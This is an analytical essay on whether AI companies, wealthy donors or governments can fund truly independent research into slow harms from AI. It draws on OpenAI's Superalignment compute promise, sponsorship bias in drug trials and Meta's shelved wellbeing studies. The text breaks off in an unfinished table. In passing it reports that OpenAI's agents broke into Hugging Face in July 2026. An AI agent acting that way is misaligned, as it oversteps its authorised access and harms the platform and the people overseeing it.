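A company's responsibility for a risk does not give it a right to direct the research. A factory that has to pay for tests of a river shouldn't also decide where inspectors take the samples. If anything, responsibility is a reason to keep control away from the company, which has the most to lose if researchers discover a harm it may have caused. A case for company control has to rest on access or expertise, but companies can provide both to researchers they didn't choose.

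OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK's AI Security Institute created. The company said no single organisation could make advanced AI safe, and that it wanted to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading laboratories. The fund covers alignment, not slow harms, but a company could contribute to a fund for long-term studies in the same way.

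The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read human DNA, offers a precedent for setting the amount in advance. According to Fist and colleagues, it devoted about 5% of its resources to research on ethical, legal and social implications. If OpenAI paid 5% of the list price of its researchers' AI use, and the average use was $2,400 a day, it would provide $3 million a year for every 100 researchers. That would more than cover the year-long trial.

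### Have companies kept their promises?

All of these arguments depend on companies delivering what they offer. The best-known test is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to that amount. About six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing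 it, and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The newsletter Tech Brew reports that a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. It later told a group of US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was still keeping that promise.

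The promise's wording makes this hard to settle. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the last. The four years don't end until July 2027. The promise also applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which matters because AI companies keep buying more. OpenAI could keep its promise by giving safety research 5% of its 2023 compute each year. If its total compute doubled annually, safety research would get 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

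The reports are therefore stronger evidence that the team lacked resources than that OpenAI broke the literal promise. The lack of resources also matters more to anyone planning a long study. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, so a five-year study would face about 20 reviews. If each review had an independent 5% chance of ending the study, its chance of surviving them all would be 36%. Support from senior staff can disappear too. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of compute, and he stopped working with the team after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.

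Anthropic's promise of shares for its public benefit fund was easier to check, because outsiders can count shares much more easily than they can measure a fraction of a company's computing power. The company has since contributed the shares. But the fund still belongs to Anthropic, so the transfer doesn't show that any researcher has received money.

OpenAI's recent grants also differ in how easily outsiders can track them. Because the company didn't name the winners of its mental health grants, outsiders had no list of projects to follow up. It did describe the projects in its later policy round, so anyone will be able to check whether they report in 2027 as planned.

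A promise of computing power could be just as easy to check. The company would state how many hours it will provide each quarter, on which type of chip and to which team, and publish how many the team received. Naming the chip matters because an hour on the oldest hardware can be worth much less than an hour on the newest.

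## Does the source of the money change what is studied and reported?

The main argument for independent funding is that a company can influence the research it pays for even if it keeps every promise about money and computing power. AI companies earn money from the products under study, so they have reason to prefer some findings, and researchers who depend on these companies may produce the preferred findings more often. Researchers call this kind of systematic difference a sponsorship effect. The evidence for one is strong in medicine and suggestive in research on social media, but for AI there are only a few individual cases.

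### Four routes of influence

Suppose an AI company pays a university to study whether its chatbot makes people lonelier. The company could influence the work in four ways, and a reader of the finished paper might not notice any of them.

| Route | What could happen | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | The company pays for a study of which users are prone to loneliness, not of which chatbot features make it worse | A sound answer to a different question |
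| Design | The trial lasts three weeks and compares the chatbot with a rival product | The design, but not the longer trial that the company turned down |
| Publication | The company releases a reassuring result and shelves a worrying one | Nothing, if the result was worrying |
| Expectation of future grants | The researchers soften their conclusions because they hope for more money | Cautious wording, which might be ordinary caution |

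Funding can bias research without anyone falsifying data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* that a company can bias a whole field by supporting scientists whose topics and methods already tend to produce favourable results. In a field of 100 researchers who each publish one paper a year, half might use methods that tend to detect harm and half might use methods that tend to miss it. If a company funds only those whose methods tend to miss harm, and the money lets them publish twice as much, their share of the papers rises from 50% to 67%, even though no researcher has changed their mind or followed an instruction.

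### Company-sponsored trials in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence because the funder of most clinical trials is disclosed, and many trials are similar enough to compare. The main review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers drew on more than 8,000 trials.

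Lundh and colleagues report most of their results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means a feature is equally common in both groups, and a higher ratio means it is more common in company-sponsored studies.

| Feature | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
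| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If 60% of independently sponsored studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would raise the figure to 76% for company-sponsored ones.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-sponsored studies and others in how well they assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or reported all their planned outcomes. Company-sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The flaws that reviewers usually check for therefore can't explain the gap. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic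 biases".

An innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so the review can't rule this out. But it doesn't easily explain why the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies, since a promising drug should have good results to support favorable conclusions.

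The row on harms is the most relevant in the table to research on slow AI harms, but it is also the weakest. It draws on four papers, and its confidence interval includes both a large bias in favour of companies and a large one against them. Lundh and colleagues rate this evidence as very low quality, compared with moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The review is therefore good evidence that sponsors make products look more effective, but it provides little evidence on whether they make products look safer.

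Research on statins, which lower cholesterol, suggests that the source of funding affects how results are interpreted at least as much as how they are measured. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal experiments, found larger benefits in studies without company funding. Yet 18 of the 19 company-funded studies drew conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of the other 28.

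The gap is much wider in studies of whether statins are worth their cost. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* counted 89 of these. None of the 54 company-sponsored studies reached a neutral or unfavourable conclusion, but 13 of the other 35 did. Nearly all the disagreement was about giving statins to people who had not yet developed heart disease, who each benefit less. To estimate value for money, researchers must choose a price, a time period and a way to value better health, and they could reasonably defend several choices for each.

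Partial company funding may affect results less than full funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with at least some company money. The results favoured the company's treatment in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. Scientists may be more likely to cite a trial that finds a treatment works, so both figures are probably higher than for trials in general.

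### The tobacco comparison

Critics of technology companies often compare them with tobacco companies, which delayed agreement on the dangers of cigarettes for decades. A company can cause such a delay even by funding good research. Lung cancer has several causes, including radon and asbestos, and research on them is useful. Suppose there are 100 papers on the causes of lung cancer, 60 of them about smoking. If cigarette companies pay for 140 excellent papers on other causes, smoking's share of the literature falls from 60% to 25%. Every paper is accurate, but a legislator who reads a few of them may conclude that the causes are complicated and that legislators need more research before they act.

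An AI company could do something similar with loneliness, which also has many causes. It could fund good research on housing, working hours or childhood friendships, but none on whether its own assistant discourages people from calling a friend. Reviewers who judged each paper separately would not notice the omission.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that large technology companies, like tobacco companies before them, use research grants to look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, shape scientists' research plans, and find academics who may be useful to them. Abdalla and Abdalla want universities to discuss what conditions to attach to the money.

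The comparison has some weaknesses, since nearly any company that gives money to universities will improve its image and meet sympathetic academics, even if its product is harmless. Similar methods therefore don't show that technology companies have distorted any findings. To show that, researchers would have to compare the results of sponsored and independent studies, as Lundh and colleagues did in medicine.

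The products also differ. A cigarette company has little use for research on harm because it can't make a safe cigarette, but an AI company can make an assistant less flattering in a week, so it has some reason to learn about a harm early and fix it quietly. AI also has large benefits, and many of its suspected slow harms may turn out to be small or imaginary. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote about technology companies in general, two years before ChatGPT was released.

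Cailin O'Connor is a philosopher of science who worked with Bak-Coleman on the social media study. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026), she writes that academics with ties to technology companies have called the comparison unfair and told her that their friends at Meta are good people and good researchers. They may well be, but a company can still bias a field by choosing which good researchers to support. The tobacco comparison is most useful for explaining how this happens, and is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is.

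### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Social media is a closer parallel to AI, because the companies hold the data and only they can run experiments across a whole platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They checked whether, in the previous three to five years, any author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of them or collaborated with their employees. The length of the period depended on each journal's disclosure rules.

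They found a tie of this kind in 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified one from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that they should have disclosed.

The 49% figure sounds worse than it is. A grant from Microsoft counts as a tie even if the article is about Facebook, and the most common tie was past collaboration, not money or a job. An article is also counted if only one author has a tie. Only 21% of authors had one, but if those authors were spread at random, about half of three-author articles would include at least one (1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51).

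The ties are concentrated among a few prominent people. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years of company funding or collaboration, the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. This pattern is consistent with the worry about future grants, because these scientists have the most to lose if a company stops working with them. But companies may seek out people who are already successful, and the study doesn't show which came first.

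Some of the same people decide what gets published. About a third of the academic editors had a tie, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names were public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that roughly 80% of the articles had at least one tie among their authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named. But the search probably missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

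The study provides some evidence on whether company ties affect which questions researchers study. Articles with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms spread information. This fits the theory that companies steer attention away from their products and toward their users. In research on mental health, the subject closest to slow AI harms, company ties were about as common as in the field as a whole.

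Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether studies with industry ties reached more favourable findings than other studies of the same question, so they have not shown a sponsorship effect like the one in medicine. Working with a company can also be the only way to do a study, as it was for the academics who studied Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election.

### Meta's research on wellbeing

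Lawsuits against Meta have produced more direct evidence of how a company manages research on its own products. In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), internal documents recorded that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

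Meta and the American school districts suing it disagree about why it stopped the research. The districts allege that Meta called off further work and dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes their claim that a staff researcher disagreed and wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. The districts also say Meta later told Congress that it had no way to measure whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relied on "cherrypicked quotes".

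Meta's fuller defence, which Firstpost reports, is that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after they stopped using it. This is a reasonable criticism, because people know when they have left Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But a company that wanted the answer could have run a better study, and if the school districts are right, Meta did not try. It could, for example, have asked people beforehand what they expected, or given them different versions of the news feed without telling them which they had.

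Documents that became public in October 2026 add to the evidence on whether funders influence which questions are studied. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rejected its own staff's attempts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. According to O'Connor, Meta's lawyers were blocking the studies, and a frustrated researcher asked whether they would approve one that covered only positive outcomes. Staff also hoped to work with the National Academies of Sciences, which advises the US government, and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". If that failed, they planned to work with another group and make sure it did not evaluate Meta's product features.

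These plans don't show how far Meta succeeded. Neither does its goal of turning academics against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for a decline in young people's mental health. *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) quotes two academics who have criticised Haidt or who Meta hoped would. Candice Odgers, a psychologist, says Meta has never approached her to shape what she says in public about social media and adolescents. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt.

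The plan may have damaged their side of the debate anyway. The technology researcher danah boyd (2026) writes in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* that scholars in this field are often accused of working for companies when their findings are politically inconvenient. Secret attempts to influence research make honest findings of no harm harder to believe, and if some fears about slow AI risks are wrong, researchers will need such findings to show it.

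Embarrassing internal messages also need careful reading. At a trial in Tennessee in August 2026, jurors saw a chat in which a Meta employee complained that he felt as if he were "in a tobacco company strategy meeting". According to MLex (2026), he said he wanted to shame his manager into providing engineers for a study of how to reduce harmful content. If so, the message is still evidence that research on harm had trouble getting resources, but not that anyone at the meeting planned to deceive the public.

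Two former Meta researchers have made a more serious allegation about data. In written answers to the US Senate, Sattizahn (2025) says Meta erased research data on child grooming and sexual harm. A Meta spokesperson said privacy laws require the company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Savage (2025) and Sattizahn reply that those laws did not apply to the research. The Senate's publication of their answers doesn't settle who is right.

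The courts have not settled whether Meta hid its findings either, although the company has lost or settled several large cases:

- In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman won $6 million from Meta and Google over harm from their platforms, according to Fortune (2026).
- A New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people, as reported in Newsday's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).
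- Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

The states had accused Meta in court of hiding research on teenage addiction, The Irish Times reported when the trial opened (*US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). The settlement ended the trial about a week later, without a verdict on the accusation.

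Publicity about harmful findings can also make companies less willing to look for them. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that in September 2021, during a controversy over leaked documents, Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop researching harm to users' mental health. According to an account of one of his emails, quoted by 9to5Mac, Zuckerberg thought Meta received more criticism than Apple over child abuse images because it reported more of them, which made its platforms look worse. An AI company could decide never to measure loneliness among its users for the same reason.

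### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had left in September after becoming frustrated with limits on what the company would publish (summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources said at least one other member of the team had also left in the months before the report.

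OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous analysis that covers AI's disruptive effects as well as its benefits. Cunningham, who now works for METR, was in a good position to know how the team worked because he co-authored its research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. But a resignation message is better evidence of a disagreement than of a suppressed result. To establish suppression, someone would have to identify a study and its finding, then show that OpenAI withheld the study because of that finding and not because the work was weak.

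OpenAI has published research on job losses since then. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) examines 921 occupations, which together employ 148 million Americans, and identifies those at risk of automation. It also concludes that early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern". *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI's study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

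Neither is a strong counterexample to Cunningham's complaint. A forecast that AI could automate many jobs may worry the public, but it also gives investors and customers reason to think the product is powerful. It would hurt OpenAI more to publish evidence that ChatGPT had already lowered the pay of a particular group of workers.

### When companies publish bad news

Other company research has been less flattering. Anthropic staff helped write the paper by Sharma and colleagues on how Claude may disempower its users, and OpenAI staff helped write the one by Fang and colleagues, which linked heavier ChatGPT use to loneliness. Critics could use both papers against the company involved.

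Facebook once talked openly about similar findings. *These Researchers Are Trying to Keep Facebook Users From Feeling Depressed* (Abril, 2019) describes how Facebook's researchers noticed that people felt worse about themselves after scrolling for a long time. They surveyed users, and the results helped persuade the company to show more posts from friends and family. The researchers had also found that people felt better when they commented on and liked posts more, which made the remedy easy for a social network to accept. The company would have found it harder to accept a finding that people should use Facebook less.

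These cases show that companies publish some unfavourable results, but not how many they suppress, because outsiders don't know how many studies each company ran. Suppose a company completes 20 studies, half of them with unfavourable results. If it publishes all ten favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones, 23% of its papers will report unfavourable results instead of 50%. The company could still cite those three papers as evidence that it reports its results openly.

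Nobody can yet compare the results of company-sponsored and independent AI studies the way Lundh and colleagues did for medicine. Strauss and colleagues compared the subjects that companies and universities study, but not their results. If 60% of independent studies and 76% of company-sponsored ones reported reassuring results, it would take about 130 studies of each kind to detect the gap reliably. Only a handful of chatbot trials have lasted three weeks or more. It is reasonable to expect a sponsorship effect in AI research, given the findings in medicine, but there is no good estimate of its size.

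### Why slow risks are more exposed

Slow harms often involve small effects, which even an honest study can easily miss. Suppose a chatbot increases loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations. A trial with 400 people in each group has only a 29% chance of detecting this, so a company that wanted a reassuring answer would probably get one by paying for a trial of ordinary size. If it then published only the trials with no significant result, each paper could be accurate, but the average effect across them would be about 0.066 standard deviations, a third below the true figure.

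Long studies also give researchers more decisions to make. With four measures of loneliness, three follow-up periods and two ways to handle people who drop out, there are 24 possible analyses, and a careful researcher could defend any of them. If their estimates vary around a true effect of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the most reassuring of the 24 would be close to zero on average. Picking the most reassuring estimate would only reduce a large effect of 0.8 to about 0.7, and readers would still see an obvious harm. The cost studies of statins are a serious parallel partly because they too depended on many defensible choices.

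Even an honest researcher can end up favoring reassuring results. Someone who hopes for a second grant may check an alarming result three times but a reassuring one only once. A five-year study might require several grant renewals, so the researcher would make many of these small decisions while a renewal was pending.

Outside researchers can correct some of these problems if they can repeat the study. When a company publishes a doubtful result about a drug, another team can usually buy the drug and test it on new patients. Studies of slow AI harms are harder to repeat because both the product and the people change. Nobody can now recruit adults who have never used a chatbot and give them the version of ChatGPT that the public first used in 2022. The company may hold the only detailed records of what early users said, and it can restrict access to them or delete them, sometimes because privacy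 law requires it.

A longer study also gives a sponsor more chances to end it. If a company stops paying for a study of eleven-year-olds after two years and says the method was flawed, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether that was the real reason without seeing the data. Another funder could start again, but with different children and a newer assistant, and would need years to reach the same point.

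## How independent is money from outside the companies?

Funding from a foundation or a government avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it can still lack independence. Many of the largest new donors will have made their money from AI companies. Funders who own no AI shares may still agree so closely about which risks matter that other subjects get no funding. Public budgets also depend on who wins elections.

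### Donors who own AI shares

A foundation's budget depends on what its donors' investments are worth. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, keeps 60% of it in AI shares and gives away 10% of the total, or $1 billion, each year. If AI shares lose half their value, the fortune shrinks to $7 billion and the annual budget to $700 million, even though the donor's priorities haven't changed.

Donors like this may soon provide a large share of American philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimated in a September 2026 interview that AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). His estimate assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares and that donors spend 10% of their assets a year. It draws on work by Nan Ransohoff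 of the payments company Stripe, who expected the listings to create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent only 5% a year, the total would be about $18.5 billion. Much of the money would go to other causes, such as global health, but even 1% of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient's public list shows for all its AI-related grants in 2025.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), an article for The Next Web, draws on the interview to argue that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". (A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.) The main example is Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Redwood had received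 $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. If donors like Coefficient come to rely on AI shares, a fall in share prices could leave less money for future investigations.

This describes the future better than the present. Coefficient's money has so far come mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, which is still partly tied to AI because Facebook's parent company, Meta, now develops it too.

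Anthropic's listing in November 2026 met half of Berger's first condition and showed how quickly such wealth can change. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company sold its shares at $83. They closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell 8.5% on the second and ended the third at $87.64. By one estimate, Anthropic's staff had pledged shares worth $23 billion, and the company's matching scheme would add another $53 billion, both valued at $95 a share. On that estimate, the second day's fall cut planned giving by more than $6 billion, about 16 times the 2025 total on Coefficient's public list.

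Research organisations can't spend this money yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put shares into donor-advised funds, which let them recommend grants later and have no minimum annual payout. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is even less certain. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price, but at the listing price a month later the pledge was worth $112 billion. Anthropic's filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a university would be unwise to hire anyone based on them.

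*Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) describes how Sam Bankman-Fried pledged to give away his cryptocurrency wealth through the effective altruism movement, then lost it all when his company, FTX, collapsed. A court later convicted him of fraud. An ordinary fall in share prices could make AI money disappear, even without fraud or a company's collapse.

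Donors with AI shares could also lose money because of the research they support. Suppose a study found that Claude made its users dependent, and this lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%. The shares that staff have pledged and the company's match would lose about $700 million, almost 20 times Redwood's grant. Each donor would bear only a small part of this loss, and many would accept it. But a donor who didn't could still affect what gets studied by funding other research instead.

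One advantage of tying funding to AI companies' fortunes is that more money is often available when more people are using their products. But share prices can fall while use keeps rising. After a crash, hundreds of millions of people would probably keep using chatbots, while a five-year study of them might lose its sponsor with two years left.

### Giving shares away or refusing the money

Coefficient makes grants and also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would give all their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. According to Manifund, the aim is to keep Coefficient's funding for AI policy independent of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect. Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the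 end of 2027.

The policy removes a direct incentive because, if a new safety rule halved the value of one of these companies, the loss would fall on the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which makes no grants for AI policy. An indirect incentive could remain because Coefficient already pays for much of AMF's work. AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes 15 years of support. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $276 million grant to AMF, of which it provided $212 million.

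If AMF sold the donated shares for $200 million and Coefficient cut its next grant to AMF by the same amount, Coefficient would have $200 million more to spend elsewhere, just as if it had kept the shares and sold them itself. There is no sign that it plans to do this. Its malaria funding is growing, and *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) includes another $2 billion for malaria grants. But to show that the incentive is gone, Coefficient would have to set its AMF grants regardless of the shares' value.

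The policy also doesn't cover the stake in Anthropic that Moskovitz and Tuna acquired as early investors. According to James Pollard of the Associated Press (2026), they moved it to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They haven't disclosed which non-profit, so outsiders can't check whether it still holds the shares or funds AI research.

The Astralis Foundation avoids much of this problem by accepting no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its funding. An Anthropic employee therefore can't threaten to withdraw a donation after an unwelcome report. But the rule, as Manifund describes it, doesn't mention investors, so it may allow donations from people who own shares in AI companies. A wealthy donor with an ordinary portfolio would also have some financial stake in AI through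 funds that own shares in large technology companies.

Refusing money limits what Astralis can do. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic's staff have pledged. It also takes no unsolicited applications, so its independence doesn't help researchers its team hasn't heard of.

### Is effective altruism too close to the industry?

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes the most sweeping recent criticism. It argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. Outsiders can partly check the first charge because it concerns money and jobs. The second is about beliefs, which a donor could hold without owning shares in an AI company.

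Some people within effective altruism have made the financial argument themselves. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's online forum, describes a loop in which effective altruists went to work for AI companies, the companies became very valuable, and the employees became rich. Their donations now fund, among others, organisations that evaluate those companies. Each step can be well-intentioned. The post raises the concern that donors' interests may gradually shape which work counts as cost-effective, and that a movement built around cost-effectiveness would find this hard to notice.

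Personal ties add to the concern. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The post criticises Anthropic's leaders for playing down their links to effective altruism. Amodei told WIRED that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Another staff member who made the same move writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that they will try to stay financially comfortable even if Anthropic's shares lose value, but acknowledges "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader replied that someone who evaluates Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe.

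Berger had answered a similar charge in September, two months before Williams's article. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith. He said Coefficient has less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders, shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, and employs many people from outside effective altruism. He also said companies shouldn't necessarily be left to regulate themselves. He accepted that effective altruism's name has "a lot of baggage" and that Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

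This is a good answer to the claim that Coefficient favours Anthropic over OpenAI, but a weaker one to Williams, whose complaint is about the whole industry. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for the new wealth, so the potential conflict will grow once staff can sell their shares.

Williams's title may overstate how far the movement has been captured, though. Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's largest donors, favours off-switches and speed limits for AI, which an industry front would be unlikely to support. Researchers could test the claim by comparing the share of Coefficient's AI grants that supports binding regulation before and after the new money arrives. A fall from 20% to 5%, for example, would make Williams's case much stronger, although a change of government could also explain it.

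### When funders think alike

A funder with no financial interest in AI can still narrow a field if it provides most of the money. Manifund's bulletin gives 2025 totals for eight funders, and Coefficient provided 72% of the combined $566 million or so. Estimates for 2026 total about $1.6 billion across twelve funders, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, and Coefficient's share is 62%. That share may overstate its current dominance, since its $1 billion for 2026 also covers catastrophic risks unrelated to AI. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming wave of philanthropy. He may prove right about philanthropy in general, but Coefficient already comes close to playing that role in AI safety.

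Adding funders helps less if they all think alike. Suppose a team wants to study whether chatbots make people lonelier, and applies to three funders that each have a 30% chance of approving a grant. If the funders decide independently, the team has a 66% chance of getting at least one grant (1 − 0.7³). If all three rely on the same view about whether loneliness matters, they will all approve or all decline, and the chance stays at 30%.

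Critics on the left and inside effective altruism both see this happening. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a growing sense among the movement's most prominent people and organisations that making advanced AI go well is "functionally all that matters". Neither piece counts grants, but the second is a notable admission from someone sympathetic to the movement.

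The same people also hold several roles. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as one of FAR.AI's five principal supporters. Having five should protect FAR.AI if any one of them leaves. FAR.AI is also one of nine organisations on a panel that advises SFF's organisers on disputed grants. The panel can't approve or veto anything, but its members could be asked about groups that compete with them for money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites MATS, a training programme that admits only 4–7% of applicants, as a success. More than 80% of MATS alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, and alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. A blind spot in how MATS selects or trains people could therefore spread to both the companies and the institutes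 that check them.

SFF's 2026 round shows how a funder's values can decide what gets funded. Its organisers said they did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, and they did not put forward some applications that SFF's own evaluators had recommended. Wanting to avoid inflammatory work is reasonable and has no obvious commercial motive. But a blunt report on how a popular chatbot harms teenagers might also inflame debate, and its researchers couldn't be sure in advance how the organisers would judge it.

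Berger defends unusual donors by arguing that philanthropy should support causes with strong ethical arguments but no majority of voters or customers behind them. AI safety was such a cause when Coefficient's predecessor began funding it about ten years ago, and a committee representing mainstream opinion might well have refused to fund it. A few donors can also change direction quickly. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges the movement to expand into neglected subjects such as AI persuasion, damage to how people form beliefs, and concentration of power. If Coefficient alone took that advice, research on several slow risks could have far more money within a year.

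### Political risk

Governments don't need AI companies' shares to rise, at least not directly, but they can abandon work for political reasons. The clearest recent example is from foreign aid, where the Trump administration's cuts to USAID in 2025 ended health programmes in many countries. Berger told Smith that the agency had room for improvement, but that some amazing work had been "catastrophically cut". A public AI research programme could end the same way. Berger also says government AI safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff.

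*Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 69% of American non-profits reported funding cuts in 2025. The figure combines public and private money, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from government. The report also argues that the biggest donors have been cautious and deferential towards the president's politics. Its publisher, the Institute for Policy Studies, campaigns for changes to charity law and gets money from a foundation that the report thanks, so its claims also need to be read with caution.

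Political pressure can also reach AI safety donors directly. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". A foundation worried about its tax status or its grantees' government contracts might avoid controversial subjects in response. Private money therefore offers only partial protection against a hostile government.

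### A test for any grant

Four questions can help a reader judge how independent a grant is. The more often the answer is no, the more independent the grant.

| Question | Coefficient's $36 million grant to Redwood | A grant from the UK's Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
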